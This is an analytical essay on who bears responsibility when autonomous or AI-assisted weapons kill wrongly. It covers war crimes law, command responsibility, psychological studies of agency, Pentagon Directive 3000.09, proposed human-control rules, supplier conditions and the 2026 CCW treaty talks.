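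In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. The title refers to the part of the blame that a human soldier would have carried, and Sparrow's worry is hardest to dismiss for this part. A pilot who deliberately bombs surrendering men is a murderer. If an autonomous aircraft does the same, a commander who sent it without enough testing is guilty of recklessness, which is serious but much less so than murder, and nobody is responsible for a wrong as bad as what happened.

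### Blaming the nearest person

Even when it is unclear who is responsible, people usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame tends to fall on the operator closest to an accident, even one who had little control over the machine. The operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

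Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again, as if he had made a mistake. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing and was replacing the sensors.

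In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged only the driver, who had been looking down shortly before the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

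Elish complains that people see the operator's mistake and overlook those of the designers and managers who created the conditions for it. She doesn't claim that operators are always innocent, and the Air France pilots did make a fatal mistake. Her argument is persuasive about her cases, but she chose famous accidents that fit the pattern, and she describes one that doesn't. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had already traced the fault to its software.

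Military inquiries have differed on whether to look beyond the crew. The Vincennes investigators faulted the crew's reading of Aegis rather than the system itself, while the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown also examined the computer's criteria and the army's training. An inquiry can avoid blaming operators for failures they had little control over if it asks who chose the displays, the criteria and the drills.

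### What the law requires

Most war crimes require intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The crime of attacking civilians requires deliberately directing an attack at them. An officer who programs drones to kill everyone in a village has that intent whatever the software does afterwards, so the drones' autonomy doesn't protect him.

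War crimes law does not cover honest mistakes, or most careless ones. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence could not. The same limit applies when people make all the decisions. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Prosecutors can choose to charge lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, under national military law.

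Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes his subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that he had effective control over them, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish what they did. The prosecutor must also show that he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the commander had information that put him on notice. Many lawyers think the Rome Statute's "should have known" test demands more of commanders, because they can fail it by not looking for information.

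The doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so it covers a commander who ignores reports that his drone operators are killing prisoners. It doesn't naturally cover one whose drone kills prisoners by itself, because a machine can't form the intent that makes a killing a crime, and the commander can't punish it afterwards.

Courts could extend command responsibility by treating the weapon as a subordinate, but the doctrine requires effective control. A commander would have that control over drones he can recall but not over drones without antennas, so he could reduce his liability by making sure that nobody could stop the attack. A court could avoid this by asking what he controlled at launch, when he could still have kept the drones on the ground.

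State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. International law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the conduct of the country. If the forces break the laws of war, the state owes compensation, even if software selected the target. But if they took all feasible precautions and civilians died anyway, there may be no breach, and so no compensation owed.

Even when a state may have breached its obligations, a court often has no power over it unless it consents. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Relatives had also sued the American government and companies that helped build Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people whom the armed forces attacked in combat,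 even by mistake. Defence contractors can therefore be very hard to sue in the United States, which makes many of these weapons.

### One hour against armoured vehicles

Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, think a person can judge an attack well before it happens. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, published in Small Wars Journal, they give the example of a commander who authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles in a set area for one hour, with the system recording everything it does.

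Suppose that 40 minutes into a mission, the system destroys a tractor towing a trailer and kills a family of four, although nobody was careless. The software doesn't learn during missions, and the developer had disclosed that it mistakes 1.2 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. The commander had good intelligence that nearly all civilians had left. The operator, who could abort the mission, had two seconds of blurred video.

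| | Matthias and Sparrow | Criminal law | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Responsible, because he accepted a known risk | No war crime, because he meant to hit armoured vehicles | Responsible, because he authorised the attack |
| Operator | Not responsible, because he had no time to judge | No war crime, because he had no intent | Responsible only for using the system properly |
| Developer | Not responsible for a limitation it disclosed | No war crime, because it had no intent | Responsible for foreseeable flaws |
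| State | Outside their arguments | Not on trial, but may owe compensation if its forces broke a rule | Accountable for its laws on such weapons |

According to Elish's account, the public will probably blame the operator, because the recording shows him watching the screen and doing nothing. The recording would also show that he had two seconds to act, but viewers would notice this only if they checked the timing.

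Who is responsible depends on the facts of the case. If the software had kept learning after delivery and had learned to attack tractors, Matthias would say nobody was responsible. If the developer had known that it sometimes classified tractors as tanks and had said nothing, much of the blame would shift to the developer. If the operator had watched a clear picture of the family for a minute, he would be seriously at fault, and possibly guilty of a crime.

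The commander's responsibility depends mostly on what he knew about traffic. If two civilian vehicles pass through the area, the chance that the system wrongly attacks at least one is 1 − 0.988², or about 2.4 per cent. With 50 vehicles, it is about 45 per cent. A commander who knew that the road was an evacuation route would have knowingly taken a serious risk with civilian lives. Yet he might still escape a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute, because it is hard to say that he knew something would happen when it was less likely than not.

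If 100 commanders each run such a mission, with two civilian vehicles in each area, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 91 per cent. Each commander can reasonably expect his own mission to go well, but the general who approved the system for the whole army can be nearly certain that somebody will die by mistake. The law of war crimes mostly deals with single attacks, so it can easily overlook the general, who best understood the risk. This is an old problem, since a general who plans a month of bombing with human pilots also knows that some bombs will kill civilians.

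The example comes from an article about H.R. 9729, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, the bill would direct the Pentagon to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating attacks with autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. Naming these people beforehand would make it harder to pick a scapegoat afterwards. It wouldn't by itself make any of them guilty of a crime if an attack hit the tractor through an honest mistake.

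### Does delegating ever remove responsibility?

Filler thinks the supposed responsibility gap is an excuse. Commanders may delegate the execution of an attack, to soldiers or to software, but they keep responsibility for it. He points to US Navy regulations, under which a captain is responsible for her ship even if it collides with another while she is asleep. If officers can't tell who is responsible for a machine's attack, an institution chose, deliberately or carelessly, to leave it unclear.

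He worries that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", in which a confidence score and a few approvals make a killing feel like something technically authorised rather than something they chose. He also warns that a record of what the system did provides accountability only if someone has to answer for what it contains.

Filler is right that an armed force can always decide who must answer. It can make a rule that whoever authorises a one-hour mission must explain every death, and may lose their command because of it. But the captain in his example loses her post without being imprisoned. Filler himself writes that the navy removes leaders for failing to build a crew that can act responsibly without them, and doesn't punish them for every failure. A rule that costs an officer their command can't make them deserve to be punished as a killer.

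This partly answers Sparrow, who asks that someone accept responsibility for the enemy's death or be capable of being held responsible for it. A commander who knows the rule, understands the weapon and agrees to use it has accepted responsibility in a real sense. He has not if his superiors give him the weapon without time to study it or permission to refuse it. He would then be a crumple zone, as an operator can be, taking the blame for something he had little control over. Filler also sees this danger and notes that claims of ignorance can push accountability down the ranks.

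He also argues that refusing to use software can be wrong if the software would have spared civilians. Figures from Wesley and Poynton seem to support this. A retired general recalled that the army could consider a young soldier ready to be a tank gunner if he correctly identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. The tests were different, and neither involved smoke, fear or an enemy in disguise. But if the difference held in combat, a commander who insisted on a human gunner over the software would also be responsible for the gunner's mistakes.

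### Following blame back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to steer or brake in time. People still blame him, because he chose to drink and knew that he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, meaning that blame for what a person does without control rests on an earlier choice he made while in control. That choice must have been free, and he must have been able to foresee roughly where it could lead.

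Tracing explains why a crew can be responsible for what a gun does in automatic mode, even though they can't intervene once a missile is a second away. They chose the mode while they still had time to think. Tracing also explains why the people who launched drones without antennas in Zaporizhzhia can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have recalled the drones.

The earlier a decision was made, the more freedom people had but the less they could foresee. An engineer who picks training pictures in peacetime has years to consider alternatives, but may not know that ten years later the software will be searching for tanks among tractors. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has raised this objection to tracing in general, arguing that people often make the choices that shape their later conduct long before they could have known the consequences.

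Pressure makes the earlier choice to delegate less free. Suppose a captain has 14 seconds before a fast missile gets too close to intercept. She switches everything to automatic, and the system mistakes her own helicopter for a second missile and shoots it down. She could have decided each shot herself, but that would have risked several hundred lives. Responsibility traces back to her decision, but if the decision was right, there is little to blame her for. She should still have to explain what she did, and the pilot's family are entitled to hear her explanation.

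Blame may also fall on whoever left the captain with only that choice. Perhaps an admiral sent the ship into range without an aircraft that could have detected the missile minutes earlier, or a ministry saved money on the equipment that identifies friendly helicopters. They had better alternatives than she did. If they could foresee that a captain would one day have to rely on automatic mode, much of the blame is theirs.

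Responsibility also depends on whether the time pressure came from outside. The enemy sets the speed of an incoming missile, but commanders in Gaza and Iran largely set the pace of targeting themselves, so they can't treat the lack of time as something outside their control. Similarly, under the Rome Statute, duress is a defence only if the threat came from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control, and a state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency.

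It is harder to judge how far fear of a faster rival excuses a government for delegating. In the two-player game, if errors do little enough harm, each government does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Each could still accept the disadvantage of not delegating, so a government that says its rival left it no choice is wrong. Both would have been better off with an agreement that each could check. If they never tried to negotiate one, that was also a choice, made earlier and more freely. A government that tried and was refused has a better excuse.

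Sometimes tracing responsibility finds only small faults. The ministry spent slightly too little, the admiral was slightly overconfident, the engineer was slightly too hurried, and none of them could have foreseen the helicopter. Computer ethicists call this the problem of many hands. No individual then deserves much blame, and the state is the best remaining candidate to hold responsible, because it employed or hired them all and can pay the family.

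### Feeling responsible

Being responsible is different from feeling responsible. An operator may feel terrible about a death he couldn't have prevented, and a general may feel nothing about one he could have. But feelings affect behaviour, and a person who feels that the machine is deciding may put less effort into checking it.

Psychologists study this partly through the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. People may give flattering answers when asked about it directly, so researchers often measure their perception of time instead. The delay between an action and its result seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily than when they act involuntarily. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, for example, officer cadets pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, just as another person either received a shock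 or didn't. The cadets then estimated the delay. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

Axel Cleeremans and his collaborators used this measure with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians in a brain scanner, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. Participants either chose freely whether to give someone a mild shock or followed an order. Their sense of agency was weaker under orders. The researchers found no clear difference between cadets and civilians, but with groups this small, they could easily have missed a modest one.

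An earlier experiment, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, also compared military participants and civilians as they gave painful shocks, either freely or under orders. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken the sense of agency even when people could choose freely, but trained officers had a stronger sense of agency. Training may help, though officers also differ from privates in age, education and the reasons they joined. The experiment measured agency by how participants misjudged a delay of a fraction of a second, which is very different from measuring conscience.

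Machines seem to have a similar but small effect. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, a separate experiment from the one with an aggressive and a cautious AI, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. In others it would kill enemies but endanger civilians, while holding back might endanger allies. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without advice from an AI, and after each decision rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

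The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second deadline and 70.8 with a 4-second deadline. In the morally difficult scenarios, the shorter deadline lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences were statistically significant, but the largest was about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and people still felt largely responsible in every condition.

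Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but the only effect on decisions they report was from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly favoured attacking, 2 per cent of those that clearly favoured not attacking and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI advice and time pressure make people feel slightly less responsible, but it doesn't show that they attack more often as a result.

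Experiments on cheating provide stronger evidence that delegation changes behaviour. Disabled World's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025) reprints a summary of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one common task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could give an AI a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie.

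A commander who tells a targeting system to favour more strikes over fewer errors is in a similar position, since he never has to order a civilian's death. The stakes are very different, and an officer knows that an inquiry may follow. But the studies suggest that explicit limits, like those in the one-hour example, are better than a general goal, because the commander has to write down what he is willing to accept.

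A conscience may not protect people from this temptation. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who divided money with a stranger gave away less when they involved an AI. Those who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they would have felt worse about making a selfish choice themselves. A conscientious officer could be drawn to an automatic mode for the same reason.

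Distance alone doesn't seem to remove guilt over killing. A 2026 review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, describes such guilt among drone operators who select and strike targets. Preliminary evidence suggests that they suffer more moral distress and burnout than operators who only watch, although rates of diagnosed post-traumatic stress may be about the same. Letting software choose the targets might spare them some of this guilt and distress.

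Filler would count that as a loss, because he thinks guilt and hesitation restrain violence. They can restrain an operator who is deciding whether to strike a house, but they don't help the operator who had two seconds of blurred video before the tractor exploded. He may feel guilty for years about something he couldn't have stopped.

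## Rules and designs meant to keep a person deciding

An operator who sees only two seconds of blurred video can do little to prevent a mistake, even if he feels guilty about it afterwards. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed ways to give him more time, limit what the weapon may attack, or deny him certain weapons. Most of these measures ease one of the pressures to delegate but do little about the others.

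### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known clause of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because this rule covers design, a Patriot battery arguably meets it by having a mode in which a person orders each shot, even if the crew keep it in automatic mode for the whole war. Another clause, as the Department of Defense summarizes it, requires the people who use such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

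The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for keeping this ambiguity. American officials defend the flexibility because a ship's gun and a drone over a city need different amounts of supervision. They also count decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon as human judgment. On that reading, a commander who authorises attacks in an area for an hour has exercised judgment even if he never sees a target.

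Other clauses of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) are more exact. They require rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic trials. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle may not select new targets when it loses its radio link. Such a drone could complete its attack on a truck the pilot had already marked, but it couldn't search for another. To let it do that, its makers would have to present it as an autonomous weapon, which normally needs a senior review.

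In that review, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before any unit receives it. This is a check on pressure inside the armed forces, because these officials don't run the programme and their careers depend less on it.

Supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks don't need the review if their targets are objects rather than people. Crews can have only a few seconds to respond to such attacks, so the exemption makes sense for a Phalanx. The 2023 version extended it to weapons that protect drones and unmanned vessels. The risk of shooting at the wrong aircraft is harder to justify for these, because an automatic mode on an empty boat saves only the boat, while one on a destroyer may save hundreds of sailors.

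The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", which are common in war. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, so either none had met the criteria or some had received waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version, officials did not answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

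Congress has made waivers somewhat harder to hide. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and say how long it should last. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for 2026. But the committees learn of a waiver only once it is in force, and the public may never hear of it.

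The directive also doesn't cover mines or apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out.

It can also change without a vote in Congress. The revision that President Trump ordered in June was due by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His memorandum requires an annual review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, Small Wars Journal reported. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. If the Pentagon finished the revision on time, it did so with little public notice, and in December 2026 the January 2023 text was still the version to rely on.

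A law would be harder to change. H.R. 9729, the House bill on naming the people responsible for each attack, is one attempt to pass one. A Senate committee also approved rules on autonomous weapons in its version of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House and Senate must still pass the same text before any clause binds the Pentagon, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants.

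### Limits on targets, area and time

Jamming makes it hard to supervise a weapon in flight, but it can't undo limits that people set before launch. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) proposed such limits in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the Red Cross. They note that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. In their view, the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them.

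Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon itself, for example by type of target, task, area and period of use, and make sure it can be switched off. They can control the surroundings by using it only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out while it operates. They can also supervise it and step in if needed.

Shorter missions reduce the number of civilians a weapon encounters. Suppose six civilian vehicles an hour drive into an area, and the software misclassifies 1.2 per cent of civilian vehicles as armoured ones. In an eight-hour mission, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.988⁴⁸, or about 44 per cent. In a one-hour mission it is about 7 per cent. A shorter mission also leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

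A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a software fault, which a limit on area may not do. If a fault makes the software classify every bus as a troop carrier, 40 drones may destroy 40 buses, even in a small area. Sending five drones limits the loss to five buses. With drones that destroy themselves on impact, the commander sets the limit by deciding how many to launch. A gun that can fire repeatedly needs a counter that stops it after a set number of attacks until a person allows more.

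Controlling the surroundings works best at sea or along a fortified border, where civilians have few reasons to be present. In a town, an army may order everyone to leave, but some people are too old, ill or frightened to go. They remain civilians under the law of war, so the order doesn't permit a commander to treat everyone who stays as a target.

All these limits depend on the figures that officers choose. A rule that requires a limited area and period, without saying how large or how long, would let an officer authorise attacks across a province for a month. Under pressure to find more targets, commanders will tend to widen the area. The Red Cross therefore wants some weapons banned, whatever limits a commander sets. According to Anews, it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting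 people would have ruled out the "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar, but not a drone that looks for propane tanks at a gas station.

### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. ARI would exempt time-critical defences and let operational commanders waive the minimum. It hopes the rule would make human approval the normal procedure and full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify for each mission.

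People's eyes make about three glances a second, so an operator can take in around 15 details in five seconds. If the evidence is already on the screen, that may be enough to notice a child beside a truck, or that an approaching aircraft is climbing. But five seconds is too short to collect more evidence by calling another unit or waiting for a better picture, or to find out that a military compound now contains a school.

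The proposed five-second minimum also wouldn't have affected the best-known cases of hurried approval. The Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and the 18th Airborne Corps' hourly goal left even more time for each decision. A legal minimum can even make hurried checks look better than they are, because an officer who has waited five seconds can truthfully report that he complied.

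If 20 drones each find a target at the same moment and their five-second countdowns start together, one operator has an average of a quarter of a second for each decision. To prevent this, Congress would have to word the rule to require five seconds of one person's attention for each target.

In many attacks the wait doesn't delay the strike, because the operator can use it while the weapon is on its way. A pilot whose drone is still 40 seconds from a truck can take five seconds to check the target and call off the attack if necessary. The wait is a disadvantage if the radio link fails before the operator has approved anything, or in a close fight between drones, where an enemy who doesn't wait can shoot first. Two drones flying at each other, each at 50 metres per second, close a 500-metre gap in five seconds.

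For a large force, having people decide on each target mainly means employing more staff. An officer who spends five seconds on each of 300 targets needs 25 minutes, but ten officers sharing the work need only two and a half. An opponent that relies on software saves ten salaries and a few minutes. Those minutes would rarely decide a battle unless the targets were about to fire or escape.

ARI's exceptions deal with these cases but weaken the rule. Commanders would most want a waiver during a hard fight, when their operators are tired, overloaded and likely to defer to the machine. A waiver that expired after one mission and required a written reason would at least leave a record. Without such conditions, a single waiver signed at the start of a war could suspend the minimum until the war ended.

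ARI's other proposal would require suppliers to show, before winning a contract and long before anyone has to decide quickly, that their systems are robust and explainable and allow human oversight. They would also have to document each system's training data, suitable uses and known failures. Commanders would then know in advance if, for example, the software mistakes some tractors for tanks. They still wouldn't know about faults that the tests missed, and a supplier that does its own testing has little reason to look hard for them.

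### Meaningful human control

Because a person can have plenty of time and still know too little to decide, critics of autonomous weapons have asked since 2013 for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British advocacy group Article 36 brought into the debate. It means that people need enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to answer for what it does. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian lawyer and a philosopher, argue that this control should allow a person to prevent a malfunction from becoming a massacre, ensure that someone can be held to account, and ensure that a moral agent rather than a machine makes decisions about life and death.

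The demand is easier to assess when it is applied to particular people.

| Person | Knowledge | Time | Power to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's crew switching a gun to automatic | What else is in the sky | Often minutes or hours beforehand | Can switch the gun off if the threat is slow enough |
| Operator launching a drone without an antenna | The area, but not the target | As long as he likes before launch | None after launch |
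| Israeli officer approving a name from Lavender, by his own account | Mainly that the target is a man | 20 seconds | Can refuse |
| American officer reviewing the school in Minab | A record years out of date | Probably hours or days | Can refuse |

The two officers had the formal power that most rules protect, but not the knowledge to use it well. In 2026 Amoroso and Tamburrini, with Diego Mauri, argued that meaningful human control should extend to decision-support systems. This makes sense because a person who approves a machine's choice without understanding it has little more control than one who launches a drone and can't recall it.

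It is hard to decide which software the rules should cover. An app that plots an analyst's notes on a map affects targeting, but few people would want a treaty to regulate it. A workable test might be whether the software picks out or ranks particular people or objects for attack. For software that does, a commander could limit how many targets one officer approves in an hour and require a second source that doesn't draw on the software's database.

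An armed force could test the officers who review targets by planting mistakes among them. Airport security services do something similar when they mix false images of guns and bombs into the X-ray pictures that their staff inspect, which shows how many the staff catch and keeps them alert. If an officer reviews 600 targets proposed by the software and 20 planted mistakes, and catches only 4 of the 20, he is probably missing about 80 per cent of similar mistakes among the software's proposals. The officer also learns not to trust the software too much. The system would need a reliable way to block fire on the planted targets, because otherwise the test could get someone killed.

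None of these measures suits a crew with an incoming missile 20 km away. Its control has to consist mainly of choosing the right settings beforehand. Some governments object to the phrase "meaningful human control" on the grounds that it suggests a person must steer every weapon. The phrase can be read more loosely, but it is then nearly as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the debate shifts to how much control each weapon needs.

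### Limits set by a supplier

Armed forces increasingly buy AI from companies that can attach conditions to its use. Anthropic didn't allow the Pentagon to use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to remove its two conditions.

In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to help with research on making them reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wouldn't let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Both sides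 claimed to oppose this use of Claude, but they disagreed about who had the right to forbid it.

Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for firms that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. The Arms Control Association calls these measures unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding it likely that the government had punished the company for speaking out. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic and left open whether a supplier should be able to restrict a weapon.

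The Pentagon has a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and no commander wants a supplier to reinterpret its conditions of use in the middle of a battle. But a company that knows its product makes dangerous mistakes is right to say so, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere.

That is also why such limits are weak. Hours after the talks with Anthropic broke down, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms bar OpenAI's model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, these terms may forbid very little, and the Pentagon can change its policy.

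Anthropic's condition also didn't cover the use of Claude inside Maven, the software people were using to choose targets, because people formally approved the strikes on Iran.

Suppliers now have a financial reason to ask for fewer guarantees that a person will decide when to fire. Small Wars Journal reports that Trump's June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. Agencies can waive this requirement for up to a year.

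### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could reduce the fear of a faster opponent because it would restrict the opponent too. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which discusses disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

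That vote was not binding. The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

An expert group had already agreed on some elements of a text, but only after weakening it. Шподарева reports that in September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The requirement would have applied to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

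Governments came to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November, with very different timetables. About 50 states led by Ireland wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft treaty that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises The Guardian. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the American broadcaster NPR.

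The American government mostly prefers that each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and some other delegations thought it sufficient. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law doesn't settle how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it. Opponents also have a less principled reason, which according to the Los Angeles Times is that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want more freedom to build autonomous weapons.

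Israel opposed binding rules too. Reports conflict on France and Germany. One lists them among the 50 states demanding a strict mandate, and another lists them among the opponents of a binding treaty. They may have wanted negotiations to start but preferred a result that didn't bind them. Ukraine and China were among the states willing to support a new protocol. A protocol might not restrict China much, because in earlier talks it defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly, as ones that learn by themselves and that nobody can stop once they have started.

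Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Delegates then argued largely over which verb the text should use. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

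Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames both governments. But diplomats quoted by The Guardian said that the Russians deliberately wasted time while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The Americans may have had no need to obstruct, since Russia was already doing it.

The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the experts would clarify which weapons existing law prohibits and which it allows states to regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so a government that refused to negotiate in 2026 can refuse again.

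Supporters of a treaty could go elsewhere, for example to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. One precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated in about a year, after the CCW had produced only partial restrictions. Over 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same pressure to leave, probably sooner, because a country can change software faster than it can lay a minefield.

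### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on human control in one area, nuclear weapons, through a statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. Russia has not joined either statement.

The Lima statement was a few words in two governments' accounts of a meeting. It provided for no inspections and did not define control. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that warns of an attack, sorts the evidence or recommends a reply. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only a machine's conclusion could keep the promise while just approving that conclusion. Stanislav Petrov had ground radars to compare with the satellite warning. The two governments could usefully add a promise that leaders will always receive such evidence from a source independent of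 the software.

According to the American delegation in Geneva, human control also came up, this time over autonomous weapons in general, when Trump and Xi met at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026. The Americans still declined a binding treaty.

### Checking a setting in the software

A rule requiring drones to wait for human approval before firing would be harder to verify than the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch crews destroy them, and replacing them would have taken months and required factories that satellites could photograph. Someone can let a drone fire without approval by changing a setting, then change it back before the next inspection.

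Reading the code might reveal such a setting, but few armed forces would allow it, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank also knows how to disguise one. The inspection would also be valid only until the next update. If the weapon uses a neural network, even honest engineers can't tell from the code everything it will attack.

Inspectors could check records of attacks instead of weapons. In 2013 the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud suggested that armed forces keep a sealed record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and did. The government would publish only a short code computed from each record. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the full record and compute the code again. A different code would show that someone had altered the record.

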